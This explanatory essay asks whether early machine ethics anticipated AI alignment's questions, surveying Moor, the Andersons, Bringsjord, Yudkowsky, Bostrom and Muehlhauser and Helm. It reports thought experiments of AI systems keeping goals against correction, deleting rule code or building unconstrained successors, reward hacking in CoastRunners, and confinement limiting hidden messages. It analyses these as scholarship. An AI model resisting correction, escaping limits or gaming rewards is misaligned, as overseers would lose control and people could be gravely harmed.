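# Did Machine Ethics Anticipate AI Alignment? Early Attempts to Program Ethics and the Claim That Alignment's Questions Were New

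## Machine ethics, AI alignment and the dispute over what was new

Researchers in machine ethics try to make machines behave ethically, usually by giving them explicit moral principles or a way to learn them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment try to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Machine ethics took shape in the early 2000s as a small academic field of philosophers and computer scientists. Much of the early writing on alignment came from a different circle that formed around the Singularity Institute (a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), the group blog LessWrong, and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

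Critics say the alignment community rediscovered old questions of moral philosophy. One reply is that these questions became new once somebody had to build the answers into a machine. But machine ethicists also tried to build ethics into machines, on a modest scale, and their results are evidence for or against that reply.

### What the two fields try to do

If a patient in a care home refuses her medicine when a robot reminds her to take it, the robot can accept the refusal, try again later, or call a doctor. Respect for her choice is a reason to leave her alone, but the harm from a missed dose is a reason to call. A machine ethicist wants the robot to settle this conflict using a built-in moral principle, and wants people to be able to trace the decision back to that principle.

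*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines this ambition using the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent. It handles money honestly because its programmers made it count correctly, but it has no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and works out from them what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and works out the legal moves. Most machine ethics aims to build explicit agents.

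An everyday example of alignment is training a chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers raters will prefer, then train the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. The developers may give the raters written guidelines, but nobody has to state a moral principle for the chatbot to apply, and the ratings reflect accuracy, usefulness and tone as well as ethics.

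Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, include two aims in alignment, which are that AI systems should match human values and that they should stay under human control. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025), in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, distinguish the fields by saying that machine ethicists embed ethical theories while alignment researchers try to get the behaviour that humans intend. The two goals often coincide, but they can conflict. A care robot that calls the doctor over the patient's objection may be following a sound principle, but it is not doing what she intends. A chatbot that helps its user write a convincing lie is doing what the user intends, but it is not following a sound principle.

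### The moral theories that builders borrowed

Utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences. The right act is whichever available one produces the greatest total well-being, with everybody affected counting equally. If well-being means only pleasure and the absence of displeasure, the theory comes down to arithmetic:

total for an action = sum, over everyone affected, of (intensity × duration × probability)

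The machine computes this for each possible action and picks the one with the highest total. The method seems well suited to a computer, although somebody still has to supply the numbers. Somebody also has to choose whether to assess single acts or, as rule utilitarians do, general rules, and the results differ. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a rule against stealing, which condemns a person who steals food for a starving child even where the single act would do more good than harm.

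In duty-based ethics, or deontology, an act is right or wrong depending on whether it conforms to moral rules. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow, and should never treat a person merely as a means. Such rules resemble those in a computer program, but problems arise when two of them conflict.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, expected duties to conflict. He called a duty prima facie if it holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Keeping promises, repairing wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them are all prima facie duties, so a person may break a lunch appointment to help the victim of an accident. Ross gave no formula for working out which duty is stronger in a given case. He left that to judgment, but a programmer has to specify how the machine will decide.

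John Rawls's reflective equilibrium is a method for arriving at moral principles. One starts from moral judgments about cases, looks for principles that fit them, and revises whichever seems less secure until the two agree. Philosophers disagree about what one may start from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the mainstream view admits only "considered judgments", while a more permissive view admits all opinions, whether firmly or loosely held, and relies on the process to sort them out.

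There are two broad ways to build ethics into a machine. In a top-down approach, programmers write in the principles in advance. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples of good or bad conduct, or from experience in its surroundings. Vishwanath and Slavkovik give the standard objection to each, that written rules cannot cover every situation and that designers have little control over what a learning machine picks up. Hybrid systems combine the two, for instance by fixing a list of duties and learning from cases how to weigh them. These categories are loose, and Zhong and colleagues warn that reasonable people will classify the same system differently. Training a chatbot on ratings is mostly bottom-up.

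### The charge and the reply

The reinvention charge is the criticism that alignment writing repeated existing moral philosophy without citing it. Its clearest target is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known theorist. The paper proposes, roughly, that a machine far more intelligent than any human should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and act on that.

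Moral philosophers already had theories much like Yudkowsky's proposal. On an ideal advisor theory, what is good for you is what a fully informed and fully rational version of you would advise you to want. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posted as crazy88 drew the comparison on LessWrong itself, writing that the proposal "shares much in common" with these theories and asking whether the known objections to them carry over. The philosopher David Sobel, for example, objects that an idealised self, having experienced a far better existence, might judge the ordinary self so limited as to be better off dead. A plan for a powerful machine should take that possibility into account. The charge of reinvention therefore concerns more than academic courtesy, because people who reinvent a theory without knowing its literature can miss faults that others have already found.

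Machine ethicists, for their part, complain that their field was overlooked. In a 2019 interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist who worked in machine ethics from its early years, recalled that most people who talked about value alignment had "little or no understanding" that his field existed.

Yudkowsky states the reply most clearly in the comments under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, where he answers the comparison with ideal advisors. Suppose you are writing a chess program, and a philosophy student tells you to have it make good moves. You ask what a good move is, and the student says it is a wise and well-informed move that will not later turn out to be bad. This is true, but you cannot turn it into code. You need a test that a computer can run on a board position to check whether it is a win. With that test, and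 the fact that the opponent is also trying to win, the program can search through possible continuations. Given unlimited computing power, it would play perfectly, and the remaining work is to approximate perfect play on a real computer.

Yudkowsky wanted the same kind of specification for "beneficial". His example is a person about to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water. A machine that only predicted human choices would correctly predict that the person will drink, but this would not help them. So the machine should separate the person's values from their beliefs, replace the mistaken belief with its own better information, and run the decision again, which produces a request for water. On this view, the ideal advisor is attractive because it sounds like a procedure that a machine could carry out or approximate.

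The chess story shows that an instruction can be sound advice to a person and useless to a programmer. It is weaker as a guide to ethics, because the programmer could copy the winning condition in chess from the rulebook, and nobody has a rulebook for beneficial outcomes. Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He wrote that an accurate model of how a human decides would be a mess, and that getting coherent advice out of it "isn't a trivial problem". He had described what an adequate specification would have to do but had not supplied one.

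### The engineering framing

Behind the reply lies a way of working, the engineering framing, which treats an ethical question as something that people must specify, build into a machine and check. Four marks identify it:

1. a stated ethical standard
2. a form of that standard that a machine can process
3. a running implementation
4. a test of whether the machine's behaviour meets the standard

These marks closely match the scheme Zhong and colleagues use to sort the field, in which a source of moral guidance feeds into a decision process and an evaluation follows. The only difference is that the second and third marks split that scheme's decision stage in two. This matters because, according to the survey, some logic-based projects offer a formalisation but little or no working system.

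Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics show that meeting one mark doesn't mean meeting the others. The laws require a robot to avoid harming humans, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. In Asimov's fiction, they meet only the first mark, a stated standard. In 2018 Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed a small humanoid robot to follow them. One module simulates the outcome of each possible action for the human and the robot, another combines the outcomes into a single score, and the robot takes the action with the best score. This adds the second and third marks. The fourth requires trials and some agreement on what would count as harm in them.

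By the same measure, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal has a stated standard and an attempt to put it in a form that a machine could process, but it has not been implemented and so has not been tested. A chatbot trained on human ratings does run, and developers can test it at length, but its standard is largely whatever the raters happened to prefer.

In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Vallor (2020) agree that putting values into computers has become a real engineering problem. But they object that alignment researchers favour concepts that suit computers, such as utility functions and agent preferences, and that these concepts have no ethical significance in themselves. If they are right, a specification can be exact and still capture the wrong thing.

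### Three versions of the novelty claim

The novelty claim is that the demands of building a machine made alignment's ethical questions new. People who make this claim can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

The priority version of the claim is that alignment writers were the first to adopt the engineering framing. One earlier project with the four marks is enough to refute it, even if no alignment writer had heard of that project. Their ignorance is relevant to the charge of reinvention, but not to who came first. The main candidates for such a project are a scheme for robots that act only on proofs in deontic logic, a formal logic of the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden; the medical advisors that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson built; and Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a software component meant to block a robot's use of lethal force when it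 would break a rule.

According to the precision version, writing ethics down for a machine exposes questions that moral philosophy had not had to answer. In the care robot example, a philosopher can write that preventing harm sometimes outweighs respect for a patient's choice, but the programmer has to specify how much harm, and after how many hours without the medicine. A critic can respond by showing that philosophers had already asked the supposedly new question in comparable detail. For example, someone programming reflective equilibrium would soon have to decide which moral judgments to feed in, but philosophers were already discussing that question in 1982, when Joseph Raz argued that a lack of confidence in a judgment is no reason to leave it out, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A critic can also argue that the programmer's question was never an ethical one,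 only a setting for a doctor to fill in. Much of the dispute over precision depends on this second objection, which needs to be settled case by case.

The conditions version holds that machines that are very capable, or that people train instead of program, raise ethical questions that weaker programmed machines do not. Gabriel and Ghazavi defend a view of this kind. They concede that worries about injustice, safety and unintended consequences apply to AI as they do to other technologies, but they think AI differs in combining intelligence with autonomy. A hammer cannot respond to its surroundings and a switch can respond in only one way, but a large network that learns can respond in so many ways that it sometimes surprises its designers, and people can build a richer set of values into it. It makes little sense to ask whether a car is compassionate, but it does make sense to ask this about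 such a network, meaning how it would behave across a wide range of circumstances, many of which nobody has tried.

Finding the same question in a weak machine, or in one that people programmed by hand, counts against the conditions version. Some of Gabriel and Ghazavi's own examples seem open to this objection. They ask who has the right to choose an AI system's values when people disagree about values, but somebody also has to choose the care robot's principle, and patients, families and doctors may well disagree about it. Their question about compassion as a standing disposition is harder to ask about a device that can only remind, wait or call. The force of the objection also depends on which condition a defender relies on. Machine ethicists did train systems early on. Zhong and colleagues list work from 2006 in which Marcello Guarini used supervised learning (training on labelled examples)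 to classify moral cases. Early work can therefore test the claim about training directly, but it can test the claim about great capability only by showing that the question never depended on capability.

So a single early system may refute one version of the claim and support another. Suppose that the builders of a care robot, working before any alignment writer, had to decide exactly when a patient's refusal stops being decisive, and found that no ethicist had worked it out. The priority version would be false. The precision version would gain about the best evidence possible, from people outside the alignment community. The conditions version would be unaffected, since a machine that reminds people to take their pills is not very capable, and its builders' difficulty did not come from high capability.

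## The case that machine ethics had already made ethics an engineering problem

In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, first presented in 1991, the computer scientist James Gips asked how robots should behave once they can move about freely, and what their "top-level instructions" should be. The second question assumes somebody will have to write those instructions. Machine ethicists of the 2000s described their work in much the same way, and critics who say alignment was nothing new can quote them at length.

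In their 2011 edited collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. A person steering an ordinary vacuum cleaner is responsible for where it goes, but a Roomba steers itself, so its designers have to make the necessary judgments beforehand.

The Andersons argue that even very simple machines need to be designed with ethics in mind. Their example is a demonstration video of a robot that does little more than set and give reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, tells her to show it the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the medicine's importance. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that she knows. When she later has guests and sends the robot away, it replies, "You don't love me anymore." The Andersons see a lack of respect for her autonomy, a probable invasion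 of her privacy, and a false suggestion that the machine can love her. The robot's designers apparently didn't treat any of these behaviours as an ethical decision.

### Making ethics computable

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) give three reasons for their project. They wanted to find out whether machines could have an ethical dimension, to avert harm as machines became more autonomous. They also wanted to advance ethical theory by making it more precise, and to find a decision procedure for an ethical theory with several duties that can compete.

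Only the first of these reasons is about machines. A moral philosopher with no interest in robots could share the other two.

The search for a decision procedure starts from W. D. Ross, who left conflicts between prima facie duties to judgment. Anderson and colleagues require an ethical theory to be consistent, cover every dilemma, be practical, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They argue that Ross's theory can fail all four tests. When two duties conflict, the theory seems to make the same act both right and wrong. It gives no single answer, so nobody can follow it. People can also excuse almost anything by claiming that whichever duty suits them is the strongest.

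The charge of inconsistency is unfair to Ross. A prima facie duty counts for or against an act without settling whether the act is right, so two duties can conflict without contradicting each other. The complaint about practicality is much stronger, at least for a programmer, who cannot simply tell a machine to use its judgment.

The Andersons demand that ethicists accept that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine", and expect them to make their knowledge more precise than they are used to. They also want programmers to defer to ethicists about which behaviour raises ethical concerns and what counts as acceptable. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons think it would be unwise to build autonomous machines at all.

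Their slogan about vagueness is slightly overstated. A program's rules can be exact while its inputs are vague. If a rule depends on whether a harm is severe, someone still has to judge the severity before entering a number, without help from the rule.

### Knowing in advance what a robot will do

The closest match to later worries about alignment is in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, by Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. They start from what they call the driving questions. How can people ensure that robots always behave ethically? How can people know this ahead of time, through reasons stated in clear English? And how can they know in advance that a robot will follow the ethical code its human overseers chose?

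The words "in advance" rule out the most obvious method, which is to test the robot on many cases and trust it if it does well. Bringsjord and colleagues object that a robot can pass every trial and still do the wrong thing next time. They want a proof instead, and propose that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a formal logic.

Bringsjord and colleagues were also concerned with catastrophe. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in his widely read essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that robots and other new technologies could endanger humanity, and he urged people to give up the dangerous ones. Bringsjord and colleagues cite Joy for the view that AI will inevitably produce robots that are very powerful and immoral. They reply that the future can be "engineered to preclude doomsday scenarios of malicious robots taking over the world". Elsewhere they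 write of the need to prevent humans from "being overrun".

That statement, from academics in machine ethics, is about catastrophic risk, human oversight and advance assurance. It also resembles Gabriel and Ghazavi's two aims for alignment, since the robot must act on a code that people selected and stay under their control. The Rensselaer group did not say which code was right. They said overseers could even mix theories, with a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a duty-based rule for mercy killing.

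Their optimism was conditional: they called the approach "impotent" if people cannot formulate an ethical code for the robot. They strongly recommended against using robots in life-or-death situations where ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in clear English, and wrote that they would not be surprised to see Joy's vision come true in those situations. The method therefore protects people only if somebody has already worked out what the machine should do and can state it clearly.

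### Which kind of machine to build

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, James Moor (2007) places his implicit and explicit ethical agents in the middle of a four-grade scale. The lowest grade is ethical impact agents, which have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Examples are a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races, which reduced the demand for enslaved boys. The highest grade is full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the main example.

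Moor uses the scale to recommend building explicit ethical agents. He thinks that full ethical agents are too ambitious a goal, at least for now, and that settling for implicit ones is "to be content with too little". According to Anderson and Anderson, he also agreed with Gips that developing an explicit agent would be a fitting "Grand Challenge" for computing.

Moor also proposed testing a robot by comparing its decisions with human judgments, or by asking it to justify its decisions and assessing the justifications. He preferred the second method because people disagree so often about the right answer. He had now covered most of what the engineering framing requires, but he had no machine. He called explicit ethical robots "futuristic", and thought the most serious objection to the project was probably that computers lacked common sense.

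Other machine ethicists argued that engineers could not put the work off. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) note that hundreds of engineers in separate teams and companies may contribute to one machine, so nobody fully understands how the finished system will respond to new inputs. If designers cannot foresee the situations, they cannot decide in advance what the machine should do in each one, and the machine has to assess its own options. They describe the field's aim as building ethical decision-making "directly into the machines".

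Allen and colleagues then use chess much as Yudkowsky does. A good chess computer wins games and a good search engine finds what its user wants, but they say that it is harder to specify good behaviour for an autonomous system. Should a robot hurry to help a stranger if this delays its owner's errands? Should the owner be able to choose the answer in the settings? Allen and colleagues write that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks but that moral behaviour has no clear specification, which is nearly all of Yudkowsky's complaint in his chess story.

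Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen expanded the argument into a book, *Moral Machines* (2009). Its stated goal, which the philosopher Peter Danielson quotes in his review, is to guide "the engineering task of designing AMAs", or artificial moral agents, and most of the book is about how engineers and philosophers should do this. Wallach and Allen ask only for "functional morality", meaning that a machine monitors and regulates its behaviour in light of the harm it may cause or the duties it may neglect, whether or not it is conscious.

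Danielson doubted that the book was as much about engineering as Wallach and Allen claimed. They had concluded that programming in a general ethical theory is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". Danielson replied that an engineer would start with something narrower, and cited Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. They took judgments about runaway trolleys that people from many backgrounds share, found that these fit the principle of double effect, and programmed it. Under this principle, roughly, causing harm as a side effect can be permissible where using harm as a means is not.

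He also observes that lifts are driverless trains that never face a trolley problem, because their enclosed shafts rule it out. Engineers can often redesign a machine's surroundings so that the ethical question never arises. Researchers trying to give machines moral judgment may overlook this solution.

### The claim that building machines improves ethics

Machine ethicists also thought their work could benefit philosophy. Anderson and colleagues wrote that making an ethical theory precise enough to compute "will likely sharpen and revise the theory itself". Moor thought that programming abstract ideas "can do much to refine them", and in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) he added that building ethical robots would help people understand ethics better.

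The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied the best-known version, "AI makes Philosophy honest", which Anderson and Anderson quote. He explained the thought in a 1995 paper about a robot called Cog, in a passage that Wallach quotes in the 2009 article *The Challenge of Moral Machines*. In philosophers' thought experiments, Dennett says, "the batteries never go dead" and everything behaves as the theory expects, so the inventor is never surprised, as someone who builds a robot can be. But Dennett also told the roboticists that their own standards varied and that they usually aimed only for "proof of concept", which shows that a program can run but reveals little about ethics.

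Allen and colleagues go further than Dennett. They say that one test of any theory of ethical decision-making must be whether a computer could carry it out, and they ask how a theory that nobody can program could be enough to guide human beings. One answer is that people bring experience and common sense to a principle, so they can follow "be kind" without a definition. If so, a program may fail because the computer lacks these, even when the theory is sound. Each time a program failed, its builders would have to work out whether the fault was in the computer or the theory.

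Most of these statements are hedged forecasts by people who were trying to establish a field. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson 2010), a popular article, calls progress in ethics a possible "side benefit" of designing ethical robots. Whether this progress occurred depends on what the builders found when they wrote their programs.

The forecasts still complicate the dispute, because they amount to the precision version of the novelty claim. Critics cite machine ethicists to show that alignment writers were not the first to treat ethics as engineering. But the same machine ethicists believed that programming ethics would expose gaps philosophers had left open, which is also how alignment's defenders answer the critics. Anyone who relies on the machine ethicists' testimony has to address that belief too.

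### From "they said it first" to "it was not new"

The argument that alignment was not new is that machine ethicists had already proposed what alignment writers proposed, which was to state ethical standards, put them into machines and check the results. Wallach (2010), in a published talk about *Moral Machines*, came close to drawing this conclusion. He listed "friendly AI", the Singularity Institute's name for its own project, as one of several names for a single field, alongside machine ethics and computational ethics.

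The statements are strong but incomplete evidence against the priority version. They show that machine ethicists had adopted the engineering framing as an aim, but meeting its last two marks also required getting a system running and testing it.

The larger conclusion that alignment's questions were not new does not follow, because people can share an aim without facing the same problem. The makers of a care robot and the designers of the far more than human intelligence that Yudkowsky described could both say they want a machine to behave well. The robot's makers have to decide when it should stop accepting a patient's refusal. Solving that problem might not help the designers, who have to decide what humanity would want if it knew more and how to get a machine to act on the answer.

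Several machine ethicists largely set aside the second problem. Allen and colleagues assured readers that advanced robots will not "enslave or exterminate us". Wallach and Allen did discuss superhuman AI, but Wallach says that discussion is in their book's last chapter. Most of the book is about how to make ethics computable with technology that exists or is close. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a published conversation, Michael Anderson recalls that he and Susan Leigh Anderson deliberately limited their research to "immediate, pragmatic concerns", hoping to convince people who regarded machine ethics as science fiction. He added that if people give little thought to how superintelligent machines should treat them, they will probably have little say in it.

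Bringsjord and colleagues are the exception, since they named a robot takeover as the danger to prevent. But their worked example has two hospital robots and two questionable actions, ending one patient's life support and delaying another's pain relief. They share alignment researchers' fear of a takeover, but they demonstrate how to hold a machine to a code that people have already written down.

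Even the aims of machine ethics and alignment sometimes differ. In the 2021 conversation, Susan Leigh Anderson was asked about the "value loading problem", which is how to get machines to understand and adopt human values and goals. She answered that designers should not build all human values into machines, because humans are prone to unethical behaviour and "we can, and should, do better than that". A machine that met her standard could still disappoint an alignment researcher by not pursuing something that people value.

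## The case that alignment asked something different

Defenders of alignment can accept that machine ethicists already treated ethics as engineering and still deny that alignment repeated their work. They can argue that very capable machines raise ethical questions that a pill-reminding robot does not, which is the conditions version of the novelty claim. They can also argue that machine ethics and alignment have different goals, which could be true even if both fields worked on the same machines.

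### Machines that people cannot correct

The argument from capability is about as old as machine ethics. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that the ethical issues of superintelligence are "quite distinct" from those of existing automation. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess.

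Some of the differences he lists concern speed and scale. A superintelligence could accelerate all research, improve its own code and copy itself almost for free, and it might follow human-level AI within days. These predictions about technology don't by themselves raise a new ethical question.

Nick Bostrom argues that designers choose a machine's top goal, which need not resemble any human motive and could be to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine then judges every option by how well it serves that goal. Adopting a different goal would usually serve the present one badly, so the machine will keep the goal it has. If it is also powerful enough to stop anyone else from changing the goal, the designers may be unable to correct their first choice.

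Bostrom asks what goal to give a machine that nobody can revise, whereas the makers of a care robot can change its goal later with an update. He answers only in outline, saying that the goal should be philanthropic and that at least all humans should get a significant share of the benefits. He also thinks designers could leave much to the machine, for example by having it estimate how people would judge an outcome after thinking about it for a very long time. This is in tension with the precision version, because designers would then have to spell out less for a more capable machine.

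Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton (2009) made the comparison with machine ethics directly in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*. They say that the field typically deals with agents that people develop step by step, that operate within a human society, and whose autonomy falls between that of current machines and that of humans. They accept that these assumptions suit the near future, but they think the assumptions make the problem much easier and need not hold for machines at or above human level.

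The care robot example relies heavily on the assumption that people can correct the robot. If it calls the doctor too often, the doctor can ignore it, the family can complain, and the manufacturer can raise the threshold in the next model. People outside the machine supply much of the good judgment. A machine that they cannot overrule would need that judgment built in from the start.

*Which consequentialism?* (2009), by the same three researchers, describes the "free variables" of theories that judge acts by their consequences. These are settings that the theory leaves open and about which people's intuitions conflict. How much pleasure makes up for a given pain? Is a preference satisfied if the person only believes it is? Should one add up well-being across a population or average it? Human consequentialists who disagree about these questions still behave much alike, because they also have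 ordinary moral intuitions that are not part of their theory. A machine built to follow only the theory would lack those intuitions, so changing a setting could lead to very different conduct.

This is good evidence that programming makes an unsettled question more important to answer, but weaker evidence that it uncovers a new one. Shulman and colleagues took their list of settings from consequentialist theories that moral philosophers had already proposed, though the philosophers could leave the question open.

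Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), think the change comes well before superintelligence, once a machine works across many domains. They write that designing a robot arm to avoid crushing people involves new programming challenges "but no new ethical challenges", and compare it to designing a flame-retardant sofa. A toaster's designers can likewise plan for bread, but if someone puts in cloth, which they did not imagine, it may catch fire.

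Deep Blue's programmers could not specify the best move for every chess position. There are too many positions, and a machine that played the moves they thought best would have played no better than they did. So they gave up predicting its moves and relied on good grounds for thinking that the moves would lead towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the designers of a general AI would need a standard of the same kind, such as acting so that the consequences do not harm humans. The machine could meet this standard only if it could foresee consequences. Its designers would also have to check what it is trying to do, since they could not check its behaviour in every situation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this is uncomfortable, and compare it to an engineer having no idea whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promising that it is very safe.

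Their own example shows that a machine can be unpredictable without being very capable, since a chess computer from the 1990s already was. Allen and colleagues had made a similar point about ordinary machines. Generality adds an open-ended range of actions, whereas a care robot that can only remind, wait or call has three options, and its makers can consider each one carefully.

### The Golem Genie

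Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, colleagues at MIRI, worked out the argument from capability in most detail in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that announces it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce those principles throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone tells it.

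Philosophers have found repugnant implications in every moral theory so far. Normally this does little damage, because nobody carries a theory out to the letter. The genie would. Muehlhauser and Helm name it after the golem, a creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows orders exactly, and give it two properties:

- Superpower: it can reshape reality, and it reaches its goals by efficient methods that people do not expect.
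- Literalness: it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and does not fill the gaps with common sense.

They expect a "machine superoptimizer" to be both powerful and literal. They use this term to mean only great skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are, and prefer it to "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with wisdom and honesty. One can test which property causes each bad result by giving the same instruction to a care robot that is just as literal but has almost no power.

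If the machine is instructed to maximise pleasure, as in hedonistic utilitarianism, the outcome depends on how its programmers define pleasure. Some neuroscientists describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. On that definition, the machine might alter human brains so that lying motionless on the ground feels as good as anything can. If any reward signal counts as pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal set to the highest possible number. A care robot with the same goal could do little more harm than telling its patient comforting lies.

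The scale of the disaster therefore depends on power, while the need to choose an exact definition comes from literalness. The underlying objection, that people value more than pleasure, depends on neither. As Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge, Robert Nozick raised this objection in 1974 by asking whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experience they liked.

A machine programmed to follow negative utilitarianism, and so to minimise suffering, painlessly kills everyone. The theory does favour this outcome, so a person who understood it perfectly and cared about nothing else would do the same if they had the power. The problem therefore doesn't depend on the machine interpreting the theory too literally. The philosopher R. N. Smart had raised the objection in 1958, using the example of a human ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity painlessly.

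If a machine is instructed to satisfy human desires, changing the desires may be easier for it than satisfying them. No world could satisfy them all, because people's preferences are inconsistent and often conflict with other people's. Rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground would solve both problems. The machine would do this only if it could rewire brains and also lacked the ordinary human understanding that changing the desires defeats the purpose. A weaker machine could do something similar on a small scale, such as talking a lonely patient into expecting fewer visits.

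Rules can conflict or leave gaps, and even a single rule against harming humans can fail, because every option, including doing nothing, may break it. Words such as "harm" also need definitions. A care robot can run into all of these problems just by following its rules literally. Muehlhauser and Helm's other objection applies only to powerful machines. If the rules are separate from the machine's goals, a superoptimizer will treat them as obstacles. It could delete the part of its code that contains them, or build a second machine without them.

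They also doubt that learning from examples would help. They retell a story in which the army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees, and found that it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, but similar failures have happened. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. That program had no power outside the game, and nobody had written its strategy by hand. A superintelligent machine would pose a further difficulty because it would create situations unlike anything in its training.

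The genie therefore combines two versions of the novelty claim. Its literalness belongs to the precision version, and the Andersons had already described it in the line about vagueness that Muehlhauser and Helm quote. Its superpower belongs to the conditions version. The story also stipulates that there is no turning back, which makes every mistake permanent. Power alone would not make mistakes permanent, since a very powerful genie could still accept corrections, and it would be much less frightening if it did.

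Muehlhauser and Helm add evidence that asking people what they value will not produce the missing specification. In one experiment, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before handing over the chosen one. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. One man cited the woman's smile, although the woman he had chosen looked solemn. This is a problem for anyone who has to write down human preferences, including the makers of weak machines. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest extrapolating people's values, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. They leave open whose values to use, how to extrapolate them, and how far they would converge.

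In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, a response to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2015) rejects a central part of this picture. He denies that implementing ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem in AI research. His objection has some force, because a machine able to outwit all of humanity could presumably learn what people mean by "harm", and it would be odd to assume that it would still take instructions too literally. But understanding what people mean is different from acting on it, as defenders of the genie argument can reply.

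### Safety engineering in place of ethics

Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox rely on this difference in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). They note that a machine could pass a test by predicting how people answer moral questions without being motivated to act on the answers. Their paper expands an earlier one by Yampolskiy, who called machine ethics "a wrong approach" in its title.

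Yampolskiy and Fox say that most work in machine ethics does little more than argue about which traditional school of ethics to install, and deals with machines of roughly human intelligence or below. They argue that no single code would satisfy everybody, and that a machine smarter than its makers could get around whatever rules they imposed. Punishing it or trading with it would not work either if it could resist punishment and needed nothing from people. They want machines that are stable and safe, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than Moor's full ethical agents, which might deliberate about what is right and reach uncertain conclusions.

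Their main challenge concerns a machine that redesigns itself. Its safety mechanism must still work after thousands of redesigns without human help, and ideally each version should produce a proof of its safety that people can check. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies roughly that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A machine may therefore be unable to show that its successor's reasoning is sound if both use the same system.

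Until someone solves this, they suggest confining such a machine and asking it only safe questions. Suppose a scientist has devised two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop. She can ask the machine which to try first. A wrong answer would lose her three years, but the machine cannot introduce a dangerous cure because she designed both herself. The reply could also be as short as one bit per cure, which would leave little room for a hidden message.

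Their description of machine ethics is not entirely fair. Bringsjord and colleagues had also wanted proofs, and had named a robot takeover as the danger. Superintelligence was a minority interest in machine ethics, but some work did address it. Bill Hibbard's *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), submitted to a symposium on machine ethics, argued that such machines could end the rough equality of intelligence among people and that society should regulate the machines' motives.

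Yampolskiy and Fox's programme also raises ethical questions. They say that a safe goal system must take account of the whole range of human values at once, so somebody still has to work out what those values are and what to do when they conflict. Proving that a redesigned machine will stay safe is the part of their programme with no counterpart in a care robot. That problem may well be new, but it is mathematical, and the novelty claim is about ethical questions.

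### Fields with different goals

Vishwanath and Slavkovik separate the fields by what each is trying to build, an argument that does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. They also find that the fields borrow from different parts of philosophy. Machine ethicists mostly use moral philosophy, while alignment researchers often take values from political philosophy and from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Machine ethicists, however, have no agreed moral theory to implement, and researchers who rely on human consensus must decide which groups to include and keep updating their systems as people's values change.

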